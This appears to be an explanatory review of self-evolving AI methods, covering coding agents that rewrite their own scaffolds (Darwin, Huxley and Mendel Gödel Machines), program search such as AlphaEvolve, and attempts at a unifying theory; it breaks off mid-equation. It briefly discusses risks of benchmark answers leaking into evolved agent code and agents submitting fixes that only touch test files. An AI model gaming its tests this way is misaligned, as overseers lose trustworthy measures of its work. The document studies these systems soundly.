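# Do self-evolution methods for AI systems share a unifying theory, and how can they be compared?

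## What is self-evolution, and what would a unifying theory of it do?

Self-evolution is a process in which an AI system helps produce a lasting change to itself or its successor, and the change is kept because a test scored it as better. The idea is decades old, but most of the working systems date from 2025 and 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counted fewer than ten papers a quarter on self-improving AI in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The methods differ a good deal, and researchers have not agreed on a theory that covers them all or on a way to tell which works best.

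*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one self-evolving system. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and open or overwrite files. The agent reads the logs of programming tasks it has attempted, picks one thing about itself to improve, and edits its own source code. The edited version then attempts a set of programming tasks and gets a score. The system discards versions that no longer run or can no longer edit code. It keeps the rest, and the better a version scores, the more likely it is to be the next one to edit itself. In one edit, the agent rebuilt its file tool, which could only show or replace a whole file, so that it could show chosen lines and replace a chosen string of text. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair jobs in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the starting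 agent.

This case illustrates most of the field's basic terms. The model is the trained neural network that produces the text and the decisions, here Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues kept it frozen, meaning they did not change its internal parameters. The edits changed the scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which includes all the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The model and its scaffold together form an agent. The evaluator scores each candidate. Here it is SWE-bench, and in other systems it is a proof checker, a learned judge or a person. A proposal is a new version sent to the evaluator, and the archive is the stored set of earlier versions from which new ones are made. The search procedure is the set of rules for choosing which archived version to change next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, those rules favour agents that score well and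 have few offspring so far. The agent can edit its own scaffold, but not these rules or the ones that decide what enters the archive.

A run is one complete, independent search, so the climb from 20% to 50% is the outcome of one run, not 80. A run's budget is the limit on what it may use, and it means little without a unit. This system's budget was 80 proposals, or about two weeks, or a large bill for model calls. Budgets that are equal in one unit can be very different in another, because a proposal may be ten lines of code that a computer checks in a second or a whole agent that has to work through 60 or 200 programming tasks before it has a score.

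### Three things under one name

Papers use "self-improvement" for things that have little in common, and Chen, Wang and Qu blame part of the confusion on a vocabulary of self-refining, self-rewarding, self-playing and self-evolving systems. A formula from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, helps to separate them:

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\ \Phi_k)$$

Here $X$ is the thing that changes, $\Phi$ is the feedback, and $I$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The subscript $k$ counts the rounds.

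If $X$ is an answer, the system is only revising its work. For example, a model writes a program that crashes, reads the error message, and fixes the bug. The system is still the same when it starts the next task. Liu and colleagues point out that this is true even if someone saves the corrected program, unless the correction also changes something the system will use again.

If $X$ is the model or the scaffold, the change lasts. The rebuilt file tool, for example, remains available for every later task. Such a change is self-evolution under the opening definition, even if the improver that produces it is fixed.

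If $X$ includes the improver $I$, the process is recursive self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a single criterion for this, whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves the tasks also edits its own code, so a better file tool should help with both. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher coding score means more skill at self-modification, but they do not measure that skill separately. They also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and its gains tapered off early. This is decent evidence that letting the editor change improves results. It is weaker evidence that the later editor is better at editing, because by the later rounds the two versions of the experiment were editing different agents.

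Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, use invented numbers to show why it is hard to tell whether an improver has got better. In their example, every improver gains 0.1 when it works on agent A and 0.8 when it works on agent B. Someone who compares an early improver working on A with a later one working on B will see a difference of 0.7 and may credit it to the later improver, although the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this mistake by giving both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Of the 26 studies in their sample that claimed a better improver, four had run this test. So when a paper calls its system recursive, the word usually means that the design allows the improver to change, and only rarely that the improver was measured and found to be better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical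 AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, has separate levels of evidence for an improver that can change and one that has got better.

### Four families of methods

In agent-code evolution, a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold and a benchmark scores each new version. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Another is SICA, where the best agent so far does the next round of editing. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a third, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, as judging an agent by the performance of all its descendants.

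Search over programs and ideas applies a similar loop to something outside the agent, such as an algorithm or a research plan. In AlphaEvolve, a prominent example, a language model rewrites pieces of code in search of better algorithms (*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, 2026). These rewrites play the role that random mutation plays in biological evolution.

In self-play, a model sets its own problems or competes with versions of itself, and training on the results changes its parameters. Liu and colleagues give two recent examples, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Absolute Zero generates reasoning tasks and checks them by running code. R-Zero alternates between training a Challenger that poses problems and training a Solver that answers them.

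Nested agents have one part that does the tasks and another that modifies it, and the modifying part can also be changed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) classifies Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent as nested agents because their procedures for making modifications are editable.

The boundaries of self-evolution are not sharp. A search that finds a faster algorithm counts as self-evolution only when the algorithm is used to train or run the AI system or its successor. Chen, Wang and Qu report that some discoveries by AlphaEvolve and its forerunner FunSearch have been used this way. The families of methods also can't be ranked by comparing their reported results directly, because they measure different things. Results for coding agents give the share of tasks solved, those for program searches give the quality of the best program found, and those for self-play give a model's accuracy after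 training.

### Three grades of theory

A "unifying theory" of self-evolution could mean a shared vocabulary, a shared formal description or a predictive theory, which are very different achievements.

A shared vocabulary lets researchers confirm that they are discussing the same thing and pool what they know about it, as species names do for botanists, but it doesn't predict how that thing will behave. Research on self-evolution does not yet have even a shared vocabulary. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that labels such as self-correction, meta-prompting and self-play hide similar mechanisms.

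A shared formal description goes further and writes every method in the same symbols, as chemists write every reaction in one notation. Chemical notation shows whether the atoms balance and makes very different reactions comparable. But it doesn't show which reactions happen by themselves, since hydrogen and oxygen turning into water and water turning into hydrogen and oxygen are both well-formed equations. The formula from Liu and colleagues is a description of this kind. So is the account from Ren and colleagues, in which self-improvement is an operator that commits lasting updates to a model or its scaffold. Such descriptions can show that two methods differ in a single component, which an experimenter can then swap. They cannot rank the methods, because a failed run fits the formula as well as a successful one.

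A predictive theory would let a researcher work out, before running anything, which method will gain more, on what task and using what resources. Thermodynamics, for example, limits an engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin to turning at most 40% of that heat into work, whatever its design. An engineer can therefore reject a proposed engine that would exceed this limit without building it.

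Evolutionary biology has an equation that sits right on the border between description and prediction, and it is worth a closer look because it concerns populations that change by selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as a first step towards a theory for AI. Let $z$ be any trait, let $f$ be fitness, meaning the rate at which an individual reproduces, and let bars stand for population averages. The Price equation is then

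$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\ z\right) + \overline{(z_{\text{offspring}} - z_{\text{parent}})}$$

where the second average gives each parent a weight in proportion to its fitness. The first term is the effect of selection: if individuals with a high $z$ reproduce more, the average of $z$ goes up. The second term is the effect of mutation, the typical difference between offspring and their parents. The equation holds for every population in this model because it is only a rearrangement of what an average is. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls it foundational, "albeit tautological".

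It becomes a prediction when someone supplies the second term from outside. Suppose there is no mutation, so that the term is zero, and let the trait be fitness itself. The result is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection:

$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}$$

Take a population in which half the members have fitness 1 and half have fitness 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so by the theorem the mean will rise by 0.5 in the next generation. If every member instead had fitness 2, the mean would be the same, but with no variance it would not rise. Both results can be calculated in advance from current measurements, and comparisons of self-evolution methods lack this kind of prediction.

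For agents that rewrite themselves, the selection term roughly corresponds to the search procedure and how strongly it favours high scorers, which is easy to calculate. The other term, how much better or worse an agent's edits make its offspring, is harder to determine. At present, this means letting the agent make the edits and then scoring the offspring. Biologists can often treat mutation as small and random, but the changes an AI system makes when it designs its successor are neither. When Harris builds this difference into the model, average fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise without additional assumptions.

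A predictive theory of self-evolution would therefore have to give an expected gain for a particular model, task, evaluator and budget. For example, given a good test suite and $10,000 to spend on model calls, we should be able to use it to work out whether it is better to evolve an agent's code or to draw thousands of independent answers and keep the best. Such a theory could turn out to be wrong, which is hardly possible for a vocabulary or a notation. The organisers of a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, were still asking, as their central question, how to build "the algorithmic foundations" for self-improving systems.

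### What depends on the answer

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make.

The argument leaves open how much each improvement helps with the next one, and forecasts of AI progress are very sensitive to that. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms increase the computing power effectively available for AI about tenfold a year. If each further step in ability takes exponentially more computing, progress is slow and steady. If ability grows in proportion to computing, progress is exponential.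 If AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more efficient, growth could be faster than exponential, at least until it hits a bottleneck, and Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown where that would happen. A forecaster who picks one of these curves is therefore assuming something about how well some method of self-improvement scales.

Investors have backed such views with money. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), counted more than $3 billion raised in six months by start-ups working on recursive self-improvement, including $1.1 billion in Ineffable Intelligence's first round. It noted that the companies were following different technical routes and that none had made the full loop work as of October 2026. In December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that another such start-up, Discovery Loop, had raised $1.2 billion and run more than 5,000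 automated improvement loops. The announcement has no figure for what the loops gained or for what another method would have gained at the same cost. Much of the capital in this field is spent on computing. Dina (2026) reported in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the start-up Recursive had committed about two-thirds of the $650 million it had raised to a single computing contract. For a company in that position, the number of proposals a method needs to achieve a given gain largely determines what that gain costs.

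## How do coding agents evolve by rewriting their own code?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. Recent coding agents also rewrite their own code, but they rely on tests instead of proofs. They differ mainly in how they choose the agent that makes the next change and in what evidence that agent uses.

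### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine starts with a program that solves problems, perhaps badly, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms, which cover the way its hardware moves from one step to the next, its own initial code, its assumptions about the environment, and ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. A utility function $u$ gives the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The proof searcher writes candidate replacement programs, and for each one it tries to prove

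$$u(\text{switch to the replacement now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

Once it has a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of continuing to search, which includes every better replacement the machine might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also rules out waiting. Schmidhuber used this to derive a global optimality theorem, which states that if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative. A system that only compared its new code with its old code could get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one. Because $u$ counts everything that happens after the switch, the proof already accounts for the effect of this rewrite on all later ones.

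Schmidhuber acknowledged the machine's limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to skip some helpful rewrites because it can't prove that they help. Time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives each program $w$ a share of the time equal to its probability $P(w)$. If $w$ needs $f$ steps to produce a proof, the searcher needs up to about $f/P(w)$. In a language of ten equally likely instructions, a program 50 instructions long has a probability of $10^{-50}$, so the search could take about $10^{50}$ times as many steps as the program itself. Computer scientists still call the searcher "optimal" because this factor does not grow with the problem, but no computer could run that many steps.

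Some rewrites would be easy to prove useful, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling a subroutine's speed with negligible drawbacks. Changes to a coding agent are rarely this easy to prove useful, because their effect depends on what a neural network with billions of parameters will write when given new tasks. Axioms could describe every multiplication inside the network, but without running the agent, there is no known way to show from them that it will fix more bugs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test-running tool, which looks certain to help but may confuse an agent if the tool was tuned for a different setup. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that such changes help without making restrictive assumptions about the system.

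The Gödel machine can make some use of observation. One of its instructions turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. But such a theorem describes only one run, which isn't enough to support a claim about future tasks. Later systems support such claims with benchmark scores, which are statistical evidence and can be wrong. Ren and colleagues place several of these systems in one line of descent, from Gödel Agent, which patches its own code while running, to the Darwin and Huxley machines.

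### The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing each rewrite

Each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. Let $\alpha_i$ be the score of agent $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $n_i$ be the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of choosing agent $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor rises steeply with the score, from about 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks to 0.5 for one that solves 50%. If neither has children, the better agent is therefore ten times as likely to become a parent. The second factor falls as an agent has more working children, which spreads the attempts across more agents. After nine working children, the agent at 50% has roughly the same weight as a childless agent at 20%. Only an agent with a perfect score can't be chosen, since it has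 no failures left to fix.

In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnosed the parent's failures in place of the agent. It received the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It had to describe one general improvement as an issue that a software engineer could work on. The system cannot change the human-written instructions for this step, a restriction that *Hyperagents* (2026) aims to remove. Showing the hidden tests to o1 also risks leaking answers into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

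The parent then carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, producing a child. The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it has shown that it can edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. About half of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code and so entered the archive, some with lower scores than their parents.

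One of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent makes it check whether its fix is empty or changes only test files, and start again if so. Other edits make agents attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents cost more to run than the original, so extra computation on each task accounts for some of the improvement.

The frozen model limits what a better scaffold can achieve. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a fixed DeepSeek model rewrote its own scaffolds for text-based games. Its progress rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, a game about following simple instructions, but did not rise in NLE, a version of the much harder game NetHack.

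The Darwin machine scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, close to the 51.0% that OpenHands, then the best open-source agent with a checked result, scored on the same 200 tasks. In the second benchmark, Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted 225 programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. This gap is to be expected, because a search that tests dozens of agents on the same 50 tasks will favour agents that happen to suit those tasks.

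Zhang and colleagues also gave the evolved scaffolds to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench scaffold scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original. The Polyglot scaffold helped much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3%, or about three more tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result fits better with the explanation that the scaffold mostly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

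To find out which parts of the design matter, they removed them one at a time, a procedure called ablation.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

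Removing the archive did by far the most damage, because without it a bad edit handicaps every later agent. The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents but whose descendants do better. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had such drops in score. Always choosing the best scorer, as SICA does in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), gives up that advantage and gained about 10 points less on SWE-bench. When the original agent did all the editing, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points, so most of the gain on SWE-bench did not require the editor to change.

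These versions had the same budget of proposals, but the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. One likely reason is that more of the full system's children worked, 51% against 33%, and went on to the longer and more expensive tests. There is also little evidence to rule out luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but each ablated version has only one reported score. The 10-point difference between the full system and the fixed editor on Polyglot is five tasks.

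### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

Both SICA and the Darwin machine assume that an agent that scores well will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. An agent may do well on the benchmark and still produce children that fail to improve, while a weaker agent may have a change in its code that later agents can build on. For their alternative, they borrowed the term "clade" from biology, where Julian Huxley used it for an ancestor and all its descendants.

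The clade metaproductivity of an agent $a$ is the quality of the best agent that its clade can be expected to contain when the budget runs out:

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)}U(a')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the current tree of agents, and $\pi$ is the search procedure that extends it. $T_B$ is the tree at the end of the search, $C(T_B,a)$ contains $a$ and its descendants in that tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks that an agent solves. This form assumes that the search correctly identifies the best agent at the end. The general definition uses whichever agent the search would select.

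The expectation is over searches that have not happened yet, so nobody can calculate it directly. Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling the tests already done on the clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

For each agent, the system draws a random success rate from the range that the results so far make plausible, then chooses the agent with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. An agent whose clade has had few tests has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen even when its estimate isn't the highest. As the budget runs out, the draws stay closer to the estimates.

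Suppose agent A scores 0.50 and has two children at 0.48 and 0.49, while agent B scores 0.45 and has two children at 0.55 and 0.60. Each of the six agents has attempted 100 tasks, and the system has to decide whether A or B should have another child.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Darwin weight | 0.167 | 0.126 | A, with probability 57% |
| Pooled clade score | 0.490 | 0.533 | B, with probability about 86% |

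Each Darwin weight is the product of the two factors, for instance $0.5\times\frac{1}{3}$ for A. The pooled scores are 147 successes in 300 attempts for A and 160 in 300 for B. Only the clade rule takes into account that both of A's children score lower than A, while both of B's score higher than B.

In a real search, the four children are also candidates, which makes the contrast smaller. The child at 0.60 ranks highest on own score, Darwin weight and pooled score, so all three rules favour it. An agent without descendants is the only member of its clade, so its pooled score is just its own score. The clade rule can therefore improve decisions about returning to an older agent, but it adds no information about a new one.

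#### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true value of clade metaproductivity could do exactly what a Gödel machine does. The theorem relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- Only the final agent counts, and there is no reward along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
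- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses one unit of it.
- The machine knows the utility function, and its proofs cost nothing.

The proof uses the fact that, in this setting, the Gödel machine always chooses between one parent and one child. The agent it keeps produces the next child, and the machine can never return to the other, so every agent it can still reach belongs to the clade of the one it keeps. The value of keeping an agent is therefore the expected final result from its clade, and the Gödel machine would choose the agent with the higher value.

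The theorem is correct, but it does little to guarantee that the working system will perform well. It assumes that proofs use no resources, although the resources they require are what make the original machine impractical. Unlike the search in the theorem, the actual search keeps an archive and can return to old agents. The theorem also requires the expected best result of a future search, which the system estimates from a pooled average of past tests, and there is no bound on how much harm errors in this estimate can do. The theorem doesn't describe how fast a lineage improves over a long run, which requires different mathematics.

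#### How well the estimate works

The case for the estimate is therefore mostly empirical. Wang and colleagues recorded the highest score among each agent's descendants in finished search trees. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, an agent's own score correlated with this number at 0.44 in SICA's tree and 0.29 in the Darwin machine's tree, while the pooled clade score correlated with it at 0.78 in the Huxley machine's tree. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. To avoid circularity, they excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the estimate.

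These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41, although on Polyglot it grows. Each number also comes from a different tree, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the predictor and the shape of the tree. Related agents also share code, so two branches may both do well because they inherited the same good file tool, even if their ancestor was no better at editing than any other agent. In that case, the clade score would still be useful for choosing parents, but it would not measure skill at self-improvement.

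The Huxley machine also tests agents one task at a time and may stop testing an agent that looks weak. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests this allows about 55 agents. If every agent had to run the Darwin machine's first 60 tasks, 800 tests would be enough for only 13 agents.

All three methods started from the same agent, which scored 40% on the SWE-bench tasks. With 800 tests each, the Huxley machine reached 56.7% (34 of 60 tasks), the Darwin machine 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30). SICA's run hit repeated errors after 360 tests because its prompts grew too long for the model. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, consistent with 18, 16 and 15 of 59 tasks (the Darwin machine's list of 60 names one exercise twice). With one score per method, a lead of two tasks is too small to rank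 them. The methods differ much more in computing time. The Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Part of that reduction comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which is unrelated to the use of clades.

A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them. With the same model, its starting agent solved 34.8% and SWE-agent, a leading human design, solved 39.6%. The evolved agent solved 11 more tasks than the starting agent and one more than SWE-agent, so the term "human-level" in the paper's title is fair for this benchmark.

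An agent's score can be misleading when it is tested on only a few tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, object that the Huxley machine gives each agent a random selection of tasks, so an agent can score well by chance if it gets easy ones. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that easy tasks tend to finish first when tests run in parallel, and that many agents solved their first ten tasks before their scores fell sharply.

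Fu and colleagues test every agent on the same tasks and also use a language model to compare two agents' code and pick the more promising one. One comparison costs about 4 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. With o3-mini attempting the tasks, their system reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 proposals and about $150. Three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%, so all four runs beat the Darwin machine's 30.7%. But the search procedure wasn't the only change, because GPT-5 mini wrote the edits in place of the original Claude model, which was no longer available.

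### The Mendel Gödel Machine: giving the editor more evidence

Choosing a good parent helps little if the parent then makes a poor edit. In the systems so far, an edit usually starts from one failed attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent has a general weakness or the task was just unusual. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence that the editor gets. Sometimes the editor still gets a single failure. In reaction-norm mutation, it gets the same agent's attempts at two different tasks and looks for a pattern. In cross-lineage hybridization, it gets two agents' attempts at the same task and tries to work out what the less successful one should learn. The system doesn't paste code between agents. All the attempts are already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

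Liu and colleagues support the idea with a simple model. An agent has $L$ features, $d$ of which are faulty, and a task succeeds only if all of the $k$ features it needs are sound. The chance of solving a random task is then

$$P=\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

With 100 features, 10 faults and 5 features per task, the chance that none of a task's features is faulty is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Suppose that a task fails because one of its five features is faulty. From this failure alone, an editor has a one-in-five chance of picking the faulty feature. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two features with the first, the chance rises to one in two.

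Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair in this model if the evidence is sound, for example if the two failures really share a cause. The proof does not show how often a language model can find that cause in two long logs. In their simulations, their method loses its advantage over the Huxley machine when comparisons do not make repairs more likely to succeed.

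The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with a budget of 200 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3%, the Huxley machine's best agent 73.3% and the Mendel machine's best 78.3%. The differences were much larger on the Polyglot subset, where Liu and colleagues ran their ablation. The last column gives the number of tasks that fits each percentage.

| Version | Polyglot-60 | Tasks solved, out of 59 |
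|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 30 |
| Full Mendel machine | 93.2% | 55 |
| Without comparisons across tasks | 79.7% | 47 |
| Without comparisons across lineages | 74.6% | 44 |
| Huxley machine, with neither | 77.9% | 46 |

Every version had the same number of tests and used about the same computing time, so differences in these do not explain the full system's lead. The gaps of 8 and 11 tasks are also larger than the choice of 59 tasks would usually produce by chance. But a search can do well by luck, for example by finding one very good edit early on. The table has a single score for each version, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense limited how many independent runs they could do. They conclude that comparisons across lineages matter more than comparisons across tasks, but that conclusion rests on a difference of three tasks.

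The Huxley machine's result makes the ablation harder to interpret. The Huxley machine has neither kind of comparison, and each ablated version has one. One ablated version solved one more task than the Huxley machine and the other solved two fewer, but both should have done better if each kind of comparison helped by itself. The two kinds may only help in combination, or the full system may have had an unusually good run. Several runs of each version could tell these explanations apart, and an ablation on a second benchmark would show whether the pattern is specific to Polyglot.

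Liu and colleagues also tested the final Polyglot agent on other benchmarks. On a set of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley machine's agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 55.0%, compared with 41.7% for the starting agent and 43.3% for the Huxley machine's agent. The scaffold from this run is clearly useful beyond the tasks used to develop it, but we would need repeated searches to know how often the method finds one as good.

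## How does search over programs and research ideas work?

The Darwin and Huxley machines search for better versions of a coding agent. The same kind of loop can search for anything that a computer can score, such as an arrangement of circles in a square, a faster piece of chip code or a machine-learning experiment. A language model proposes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and a search procedure picks an earlier program for the model to develop next. In most of these systems, only the stored programs improve, while the model and the search procedure stay the same. At least one result also counts as self-evolution, because Google used an AlphaEvolve discovery to speed up the training of AlphaEvolve's own language model.

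The two main kinds of search are evolutionary systems, which treat the stored programs as a population and are designed to keep it varied, and tree searches, which focus on choosing which line of descent to extend.

### Evolving a population of programs

FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, paired a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator, because language models often produce plausible but false statements (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Most such errors do little harm when an evaluator runs the code, since a program that doesn't work gets a poor score and the search moves on. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. It tried 2 million programs for one problem in combinatorics, at a cost of $800 to $1,400, according to *The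 Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026).

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to whole files with hundreds of lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, and the evaluator can spend hours on each one. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the function that scores the result. Each round then has five steps:

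1. The database supplies a parent program and a few other programs as "inspirations".
2. The system puts them all into a prompt, along with their scores and instructions for making changes.
3. The model writes its edits, each of which gives a passage from the parent and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program, usually on easy tests first so that bad programs fail cheaply.
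5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

In one illustration, the prompt contains an earlier image classifier with 79.6% accuracy and one with 86.2% for the model to change. The model adds three blocks to the network and switches to a different training algorithm. Including several programs in the prompt also allows the model to combine ideas from separate lineages.

Like the Darwin machine's archive, the database has to stop the relatives of one early success from crowding out weaker programs with more potential. One precaution is to divide the population into islands that evolve separately from the same starting program. A new program joins its parent's island, and good programs occasionally migrate to another. FunSearch also periodically restarted weak islands with programs from the surviving ones.

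The other precaution is MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score and keeps only the best program in each cell. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for ranking search results, uses two features: code length and how much the code differs from the rest of the population. Suppose each feature has ten bins, giving 100 cells, and the best program is long and scores 0.90. A similar program that scores 0.85 falls into the same cell, so MAP-Elites discards it. A short program that scores 0.60 survives if its own cell is empty, and it may contain an idea that the long programs lack.

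Novikov and colleagues write that MAP-Elites and islands inspired their database but, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes, they give no further details. Outsiders therefore mostly study open-source systems, especially *OpenEvolve* (2025), which was presented as an implementation of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve gives each island its own grid and keeps an archive of the top programs from all islands.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is designed to need far fewer proposals. One of its rules for choosing parents is nearly the Darwin machine's, except that it compares each score with the island's median instead of a fixed 0.5. To avoid testing the same idea twice, the system computes how similar new code is to the island's existing programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. Several language models write the edits,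 and the system uses those with higher rewards more often. An edit that beats both its parent and the initial program by $g$ earns its model a reward of $e^g-1$, and any other edit earns nothing. This favours models that sometimes make large improvements over those that reliably make small ones.

ShinkaEvolve narrowly beat AlphaEvolve, with only 150 proposals, at fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii (2.63598 against 2.63586). The prompt may explain part of this result. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that the prompt included the best known result and hints such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three when they removed most of the hints.

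#### A result that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Some other methods use fewer than 49, but they either work only in special kinds of arithmetic or can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Repeated application reduces the work by a larger factor as the matrices grow. With AlphaEvolve's method, the work of multiplying $n\times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{2.792}$, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's.

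Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a certain table of numbers as a sum:

$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_r\otimes v_r\otimes w_r$$

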